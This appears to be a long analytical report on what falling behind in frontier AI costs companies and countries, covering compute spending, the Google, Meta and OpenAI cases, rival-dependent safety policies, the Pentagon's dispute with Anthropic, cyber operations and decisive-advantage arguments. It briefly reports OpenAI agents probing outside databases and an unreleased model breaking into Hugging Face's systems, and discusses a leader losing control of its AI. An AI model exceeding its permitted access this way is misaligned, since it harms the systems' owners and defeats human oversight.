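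Most of the capital goes on compute, which Epoch AI considers the biggest factor in deciding which companies can compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that Anthropic blamed the increase mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, so running short of chips is costly even for a leader.

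Losing revenue does more damage to a company with long contracts. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. It owes that money no matter how its business does. If its third-quarter revenue had been a fifth lower and its compute bill the same, the amount left after paying for compute would have fallen by nearly half, from about $7.1 billion to $3.7 billion.

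The evidence that a lagging company loses staff is weaker. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and rival offers to top engineers in the eight or nine figures. A company in trouble has to match such offers, often with shares that people expect to do less well. But people also leave for reasons other than a lag. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI while it was ahead, because they doubted it would develop AI safely (NPR, *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records*, 2026).

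### Google after ChatGPT

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. But when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had not released a comparable product, and its managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, contained a mistake about a space telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

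Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and released the largest version of its new model, Gemini, in February 2024. It was roughly as good as GPT-4, which was then 11 months old. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had also left Google. In August 2024, the company paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought one of them, Noam Shazeer, back from a start-up.

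Google took about three years to recover fully. Gemini 3 Pro put it at the frontier in November 2025, and two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own. By August 2026 Google was months behind again. It first released its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, only to people defending computer systems, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). In late November Google's best model was still behind Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis's index.

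The lag did little visible damage to Google's main business. Alphabet's revenue, mostly from advertising, grew from $283 billion in 2022 to $350 billion in 2024. Google lost the chance to lead a new market as ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot, but it still had the money to try again. A start-up with the same lag would probably have had to sell itself or find a niche.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's lag was longer. It released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025. Developers were disappointed, partly because the version that had done well on the voting site Arena was an experimental one they couldn't download. Meta delayed the largest model, Behemoth. Epoch AI mentions reports that the company considered abandoning it for a closed model, a year after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open models the path forward.

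Zuckerberg responded by spending. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's capital spending that year was about $72 billion, mostly on data centres and chips.

Meta's new laboratory took most of a year to release anything. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, cut the company's lag by about 14 months, but Meta was still behind the leaders despite its spending and hiring. One case isn't enough to tell whether more money would have closed the gap.

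Meta could afford the attempt because its customers weren't paying for its models. Its revenue, nearly all from advertising, grew by about 22% to $201 billion in 2025, the year Llama 4 disappointed. Falling behind cost Meta mainly the money it spent trying to catch up.

### OpenAI as Anthropic passed it

OpenAI lost its commercial lead before its best public model fell behind. On Epoch AI's index, no public Claude model beat GPT-5.5 Pro until Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. But in April, more American businesses paid Anthropic than OpenAI for the first time, according to Tech Times' *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026). In May 2025, only 9% of the businesses that Ramp tracks paid Anthropic.

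The main reason was Claude Code, which writes and edits software. Anthropic launched it to the public in mid-2025, and by February 2026 it was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. At Uber, the share of engineers using it rose from 32% to 84% between December and March, and the company spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. PitchBook puts Claude Code's share of the market for coding tools in large companies at 54%. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, so a company that was ahead on coding could be ahead on revenue regardless of its score on a general index.

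OpenAI didn't lose its customers, as Ramp's figures show:

| Share of businesses paying | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 32.3% | 40.6% |
| Any AI supplier | 50.6% | 56.8% |
| Both Anthropic and OpenAI, at least | 16.1% | 28.6% |

The last row follows from the others. The two companies' shares add up to more than the share of businesses that pay any AI company, so some businesses must be paying both. By October, at least half of the businesses that bought AI were. Ramp's customers include unusually many technology start-ups, so the shares don't describe the whole economy, and they count who pays, not how much. But they suggest that OpenAI's problem was that new spending went to other companies.

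Anthropic also passed OpenAI in valuation. In May it was valued at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* mentions changes to OpenAI's leadership and products, as well as reports that it had missed some internal targets for revenue and users. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, replied that the company was facing a "vertical wall of demand".

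OpenAI's weaker product had barely begun to make capital more expensive for it, though. Raising $65 billion at its own valuation would have cost OpenAI 7.6% of the company, compared with the 6.7% that Anthropic gave up.

It also partly reversed. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* that by August OpenAI was regaining ground in business spending, while Fable 5 was selling less well than expected. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, then GPT-6.1 Sol, which was as good at agentic coding for a fifth of the cost. In October business spending on OpenAI's models grew by 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's. Anthropic still had more business customers, and in November its Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI has put its own stock-market listing on hold. Altman called a listing this year "ill-advised" because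 of concern over AI safety, so the delay isn't good evidence that investors had lost interest.

### What softens a lag

Google and Meta could also put their models into products that billions of people already used, so they didn't have to win each user from a better chatbot. Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI and, unlike Google, Meta or Microsoft, has no large advertising or cloud business to fall back on, so a six-month lag would probably hurt it far more than it hurt Google.

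Google also owns shares in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and resells its models. When Anthropic takes a customer from Gemini, Google gets some of the money back. Amazon is in the same position. Helping the leader helps protect both companies from losses if their own models fall behind.

A follower can also compete by charging less. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the head of the technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" for the leading developers. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model to a fifth of its previous level in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. But customers who want the cheapest model don't bring in much money, and they can also turn to free ones. At Vercel, a service that routes requests between models, open models handled more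 than half of all text in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

Some jobs don't need the best model. Customer service made up 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify in October, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian thinks fast, cheap models suit it well. A company whose model is six months old can still do good business in customer service.

Elon Musk's SpaceXAI shows that a company can gain customers while it is behind. In August its Grok model was about six months behind. In October the share of Ramp's businesses paying the company rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, a faster rise than either leader's. Kharazian credits its coding tool, a popular agent and an immense advantage in compute. SpaceXAI is still a small supplier, and one month of growth doesn't establish a trend. But its compute gives it a way to catch up that a poorer follower wouldn't have.

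### A rival under the same government

When OpenAI falls behind Anthropic, the best models are still American. A business can change suppliers without an export licence. The government can buy from whichever company is ahead, but the two may fail to agree on terms. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give the armed forces unrestricted access to its models.

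Courts and regulators can also deal with the leader's misconduct. A company that thinks a competitor has stolen its secrets can sue. After OpenAI's agents probed outside databases in 2026, California's attorney general issued a subpoena requiring the company to hand over evidence.

Ideas and people move easily between companies in the same place. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Even outsiders can sometimes rebuild a breakthrough quickly. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. All this helps followers, but the freedom to change jobs also lets a rich leader hire a follower's best researchers.

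Rival companies can distrust each other even when they share a government. If Anthropic's leaders doubt that OpenAI can build powerful AI safely, they have a reason to hurry when OpenAI is ahead. As in the earlier example of a laggard's choice, doubting that the company in front is careful can justify hurrying even when enmity is no higher.

### What competition law prevents

Rival companies in the same country that want to slow down together face a legal problem that governments don't. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. Executives can go to prison for the worst offences, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

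Safety is a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, so a trade body couldn't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to delay their next models might have to rely on the same argument.

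Each company can slow down on its own, and companies can jointly ask for a law that slows everyone. Agreeing on common testing standards is also much safer legally than agreeing to limit training, as long as the standards don't shut anyone out of the market. But Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful ways to coordinate on pace are "legally challenging" and need government support. President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, as the newsletter writer Alberto reports, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House later that month didn't limit the pace of AI development.

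Legal suspicion of an agreement to slow down is justified because, if every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, followers lose their chance to catch up, and customers may pay more for longer. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead when he made them. The agreement could still be worth having if the danger is serious enough, but the companies that profit from it shouldn't be the only ones to decide.

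### Promises that depend on rivals

Since companies can't safely agree to slow down together, some have published rules for how they will respond to one another. The oldest is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

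In the terms of the race model, OpenAI promised to have no enmity towards a careful rival. But OpenAI also decides whether a rival is careful and how close that rival is to success, so nobody can easily hold it to the promise. If two leading companies stopped competing, they would probably also have to satisfy competition regulators.

OpenAI's promise to step aside may already be obsolete. The company left it out of a new set of principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The promise was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in August, but a competitor would be unwise to count on it.

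Under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. It also says it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

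Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it. The conditions stop OpenAI from becoming as careless as a rival but allow it to come close, so the most careless company at the frontier can affect how careful OpenAI has to be. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework to its newest model on 1 September.

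Anthropic made its own rules more dependent on competitors in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Under the new policy, it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company's reasoning was that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has three commitments about competitors:

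| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
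| A competitor adopts a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was roughly a doubling, which is close to the second threshold.

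The first commitment in the table is the strictest, but it may rarely apply. OpenAI's best public model was only two months behind Anthropic's in August, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else would soon catch up. The policy also has no binding commitment for a close contest with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in the race model. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

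*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously welcomes the change, arguing that honest limits are better than promises a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Do leaders pull safety standards up?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a frontier company can make the whole industry safer by setting an example, which he calls a race to the top. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks setting an example works best for the leader, though a follower can do it too. He concedes that commercial competition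 also drives a "very real" race to the bottom.

Some of the evidence supports him. Anthropic published the first policy of its kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by May 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and Altman soon promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Google's restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon also resembled Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in April, though fear of lawsuits or regulators could explain that equally well.

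The February change is the best evidence for the opposite view. Anthropic weakened its central promise because of what competitors might do, even while it was gaining customers quickly. It said that only some parts of its plan to influence the industry had worked. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less careful competitors. By thezvi's reading, it also tells them that it will lose to those competitors unless it automates AI research, the process Amodei most wants to slow down.

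The practices that spread between companies have mostly been easy to adopt, such as publishing a policy or letting evaluators in, while keeping the promise that Anthropic dropped could have delayed it by months. Its commitment to copy a competitor's better safety measures likewise applies only when the cost is comparable and no delay is required. Companies therefore seem much less likely to follow a leader's example when doing so would use up a lead than when it takes little time.

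That pattern has exceptions. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October launch because the model had failed internal safety tests, even though the company was trying to regain customers. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November without waiting for anyone else. Neither company was far behind at the time, so these cases are weak evidence of what a follower would do if it were losing money and staff.

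Karpf doubts that voluntary standards would survive that pressure. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. Without such a requirement, a company that is falling behind can decide how much access its evaluators keep.

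## How a lag in models becomes a military disadvantage

A six-month lag in AI models puts a country at a military disadvantage only if its rival's armed forces can use the better model. The rival's government first needs an agreement with the company that built it. Security officials then have to approve the model for classified networks, engineers have to connect it to military data, and staff have to learn what it does well and badly. Some uses also need new equipment, such as drones, or new doctrine (the principles by which armed forces plan and fight).

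For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior national security figures, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to someone who sits down to a feast with their jaw wired shut. The paper also draws a parallel with factory owners who at first only replaced their central steam engine with an electric motor, and made larger gains later, when they reorganised the work.

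### How long adoption takes

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that an American lead of three to seven months is "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Those delays are long compared with six months. The Pentagon can now choose some suppliers in days, but the security approval that follows can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a report on the Pentagon's AI chief.

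Slow adoption doesn't make a lag disappear, though. If both sides are equally slow, the follower's forces still get each capability six months after the leader's. The lag stops mattering only if the follower is quicker to put its models into service, as in this example with invented delays:

| Armed forces | Months behind in models | Months to put a model into service | Months behind the frontier in the field |
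|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Slow follower | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Quick follower | 6 | 6 | 12 |

A country whose best models are worse than the leader's can still have better ones in military use if it deploys them faster. Aaron Estes, a former intelligence official quoted in The Cipher Brief, argues that once models are good enough, a three-month gap can disappear if the side that is behind is better at putting AI to work.

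It isn't clear that China is quicker than the United States to adopt AI for military use. The Cipher Brief says that China could use its technology industry for military purposes tomorrow, while the United States would have to pass a bill first. But the Pentagon signed contracts with several AI companies in 2026, and the article's main example of Chinese adoption is DeepSeek's part in modernising military healthcare, which is not a combat use.

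The same model can also be much less useful on a military network. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous American official who estimated that 20 minutes of work at home with Claude would take four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's general AI portal already offered models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, but its users couldn't build agents or connect a model to their email. If this one person's estimate is even roughly right, poor access slowed that official's work far more than a six-month lag in models would have.

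The best model may not be available on the battlefield. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so troops can't build them into weapons and would lose access to them if an enemy cut the connection. A weaker model that runs inside a drone could be more useful in those conditions.

### The Maven targeting system

Maven Smart System is the American armed forces' main software for combining intelligence and finding targets. It brings together satellite images, drone video, radar data and written reports, and uses AI to pick out possible targets such as vehicles and weapons stores. Palantir, which develops the system, says people remain responsible for approving strikes.

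The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). The Pentagon did not decide to make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding until March 2026 (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). By September, more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

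The Marine Corps gave Maven to a few dozen units in August 2025 and opened it to the whole service in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It is still encouraging each command to appoint someone to lead the introduction. Maven took nine years to go from analyzing its first drone footage to being available to every Marine unit, 18 times as long as a six-month lag.

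The result was a large gain in speed. Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, which is about one every three minutes. (The number doesn't show whether they were the right targets.)

A new model can reach the field in less than nine years. Much of that time went into building the Maven platform, connecting it to data and spreading it through the armed forces. Claude was added much later. The US government had used Anthropic's models only since 2024, and Claude was helping to analyse intelligence in the Iran war. Armed forces that already have a platform like Maven can therefore benefit from a better model much sooner than those still building one.

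### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government doesn't automatically get to use its own country's best model. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon then asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

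On 27 February 2026, a day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the armed forces six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which required Pentagon contractors to stop using Claude for defence work. The US government had never done this to an American company. A memo described in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and allowed exceptions only for critical operations with no workable alternative.

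Many users resisted dropping Claude. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some delayed in the hope of a settlement, while others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because its developers had made them with Claude Code. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

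The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it no longer used Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. By its account, the change took just over seven months. People disagree about when Maven itself switched. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that it had done so months earlier, but several people told the BBC that the armed forces were still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran.

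The disruption of switching probably hurt the Pentagon more than any loss in model quality, because OpenAI was only about two months behind Anthropic in August. Michael says that Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find xAI's Grok much faster, though he is defending his own department's decision. In March, a contractor told Military Times that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers.

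Michael also thinks that depending on one model would have been a mistake even without a dispute, because its developer could have fallen behind. Having several companies near the frontier lets a government avoid this dependence. A government with only one strong developer has to accept that company's terms, force it to cooperate, or use a worse model.

In August a federal judge in California ruled against one version of the designation, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court upheld it because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. A country whose armed forces depend on a foreign company has even more reason to worry about such changes. The government has asked the full court not to rehear the case, but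 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing.

### Why cyber operations are different

A lead in hacking can be useful almost immediately, because the targets are already online and nobody has to build a factory or move equipment to reach them. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff used Anthropic's Mythos models throughout the dispute. In May, Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and repairing software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

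The advantage also fades quickly, because a flaw is useless to an attacker once the software's owner has repaired it. Suppose the leader's model finds 100 flaws that the follower's model can't find for another six months. If owners repair half of the remaining flaws every three months, 25 will still be open when the follower catches up, compared with 71 if it takes them a year to repair half.

If flaws are repaired quickly, the leader gets most of the benefit before the follower can find them too. Slower repairs give the leader longer to use the flaws, but also give the follower more time to use them once it catches up. Either way, some of the damage lasts, since a government that loses its weapons designs or the names of its agents during those six months can't make them secret again when its models improve.

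How much damage a state could do this way is uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. Their evidence predates the recent jump in AI hacking ability and may be out of date, but it is still a reason not to assume that a model that can break into many systems can also disable a country's armed forces. The leader can also use its model to repair its own systems before the follower catches up, which leaves the follower with fewer targets.

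### Counting AI workers

A country's strength also depends on how many copies of a model it can run. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks this matters more than a lead of a few months in research. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could use its estimated ninefold advantage in compute to run about nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy or the armed forces. Parrack argues this would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

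The ratio could be even higher if China put much of its compute into research. With China's total as 1 unit and America's as 9, China would have half a unit left to run AI workers if it used half a unit for research. An American company could match that research with half a unit, leaving the United States with 8.5 units, or 17 times as much as China. If three American companies each matched it separately, the United States would still have 15 times as much.

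On this view, a country with plenty of chips and slightly older models could be stronger than one with the newest model and few chips. An advantage in compute is also harder to take away, because spies can't copy a data centre the way they can copy a model's weights.

The 9-to-1 ratio is a rough guide to military strength at best. Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary widely, and most of the chips belong to companies that use them for research and to serve paying customers. One possible objection Parrack lists is that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. The ratio also assumes that each AI worker needs the same amount of compute in both countries. If Chinese models could do the same work with half as much, the ratio would fall to 4.5 to 1.

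Extra AI workers help most with jobs that many of them can do at once, such as checking software for flaws or reading intercepted messages. They help less when a military is short of ships or ammunition. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises Dario Amodei for claiming that Chinese AI projects with a lead could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. A country that leads in AI models still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the drones to the war, and it may be behind in all of these.

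### The argument for a decisive advantage

Some people think that sufficiently advanced AI would make these obstacles unimportant, and expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, even over nuclear powers. Amadori and colleagues set out the argument in steps. First, AI takes over AI research, so the leader pulls further ahead. The leader then uses its AI to design new weapons and automate the factories that make them. These weapons might include much better missile defences, huge coordinated drone swarms, and cyberattacks that prevent a rival from retaliating. Finally, the leader uses or threatens to use them to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its lead permanent.

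Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of mere months could be decisive, and that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". Both claims can be true only if a lead of months in AI can become a lead of years in weapons.

Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and navies might be able to find submarines designed to stay hidden for decades. A follower six months behind would be missing progress that would once have taken five years. The example is not a forecast, and it covers only knowledge of how to build sensors, not the time needed to install them across an ocean.

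### Defeating nuclear retaliation

Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it both caused a very sudden leap in military capability and prevented a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate.

The second condition is extremely demanding because the attacker has to stop almost every warhead. Katzke and Futerman think the United States might win an all-out war with China, but that it wouldn't risk losing a major city to do so. Suppose that a country can retaliate with 100 warheads, and that the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one. The probability that at least one gets through is

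$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If the attacker had a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead, it would still have about a 10% chance of losing a city. This assumes that the warheads succeed or fail independently. A cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders might stop all of them or none. But the attacker couldn't fully test such an attack in advance, and would risk losing its cities if it didn't work the first time.

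The condition about a sudden leap matters because, if progress were gradual, rivals would see the danger early enough to interfere, and much of the new knowledge would spread to them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point by imagining numbered levels of AI capability. A decisive advantage may require a large lead, such as level 30 against level 15, though people who expect such an advantage often seem to assume that at some point a one-level lead will be enough.

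A lead that large would be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at security level 2 or 3 out of 5, and only level 5 would stop the most determined theft by a well-resourced state. They also cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that a country could quickly turn a lead in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on how many important weapons a country has.

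Both papers add that a sudden leap would make it harder for the leader to control its own AI. If the leader lost control, no country would have the decisive advantage. This is a good argument against racing for it, but a follower has little reason to be reassured, because it would suffer the disaster too.

These replies show that being first wouldn't automatically bring dominance, but they don't rule it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their points are inconclusive, partly because AI could help companies improve their security. Smooth progress can also leave rivals little time to respond. In Gan's example, smoothly accelerating research turned a six-month lag into a very large gap in capability. The leader would still have needed to build its weapons and make them work against nuclear forces before the follower caught up.

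A lag could be dangerous long before anyone could win a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if a government merely believes a rival can find its missiles and submarines, it may keep its nuclear forces closer to launch. A false alarm would then be more likely to start a war.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, in August 1949. That lag was about eight times as long as the lags between countries' AI models today. The bomb was also the kind of sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman describe, and the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear. If a lead in one technology were enough for dominance, the United States should have had it then.

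The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin for almost a year. The United States had only 9 atomic bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948. In 1948 a team needed about two days to assemble each bomb, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but wouldn't by itself force a surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

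The monopoly also ended earlier than the Americans expected. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies had given the Soviets secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Leading AI companies face the same risk of theft.

One case can't show that a technological lead will never be decisive. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and never seriously tried to disarm the Soviet Union, and a more aggressive government might have used its nuclear monopoly differently. Waiting also favored the United States, whose stockpile had grown to about 170 bombs by 1949. An AI developer with enough chips can create thousands of copies of a model far more quickly than anyone could produce plutonium.

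The atomic bomb mattered immediately in a war already under way. Japan announced its surrender six days after the attack on Nagasaki, although it was already close to defeat and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. A new capability is worth much more to a country that is already fighting, can deliver it, and faces an enemy with no time to catch up.

### What six months would cost

At present, a six-month lag in models would probably make a major military power somewhat slower and worse at analysing intelligence, planning operations and writing software. Cyberattacks could also expose its secrets or cut off its access to important systems before it had the tools to protect them. These losses would be worst during a war, especially against an enemy that could put new models into service within weeks. But the lag wouldn't remove a country's nuclear deterrent or make its ships and missiles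 obsolete, and the country could make up for it by adopting new models a few months faster than its rival.

If progress were twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, a follower six months behind would be missing as much progress as one a year behind at the earlier speed. That would considerably worsen its disadvantage in cyber operations and intelligence. The lag would still be short compared with the time needed to design and build most weapons.

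If AI progress became ten times faster, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the earlier speed, slightly longer than the American nuclear monopoly lasted. But slow adoption would also set a military back ten times as far. A leader that took 18 months to approve a model would be sending its forces into battle with AI that was the equivalent of 15 years out of date, and a follower that took six months would have better models in the field.

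Military equipment wouldn't necessarily improve ten times as fast, because factories, shipyards and tests take time. If production and testing remained slow, a follower would lose ground first in hacking, intelligence and planning, and its nuclear forces would probably still deter an attack. If AI also made it much faster to build and deploy weapons, six months might be long enough for the leader to threaten those forces. To do so, the leader would need to be able to find and stop nearly every warhead before the follower gained the same abilities.

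## How governments act when a rival government is ahead

A government that falls behind a foreign rival has to decide what to do before it knows how the rival will use its better AI. No court can make the rival give up a dangerous lead, and a government that waits for proof of hostile intent may be unable to respond by then.

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may prefer to fight while it still can. The rival can promise not to abuse its position, but nobody can enforce that promise once the rival is strong enough to break it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war in their list of catastrophic risks from AI for this reason.

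A lagging government's beliefs about its rival's lead can matter more than the lead's true size. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack because it believed its rival's AI was about to do so. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that states haven't made clear which uses of AI they would treat as a reason to fight, so a government could provoke a war without meaning to.

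Two contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before anyone has very powerful AI, when governments know least about each other's progress, and that a fast, open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it rewards carelessness. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but the leading companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so Brundage's worry fits present conditions better.

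### Crash programmes and espionage

The most obvious response to falling behind is to spend more. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, even though the United States was already ahead. A country that is behind has more reason to start such a programme but may get less from it, especially if it can't buy enough chips.

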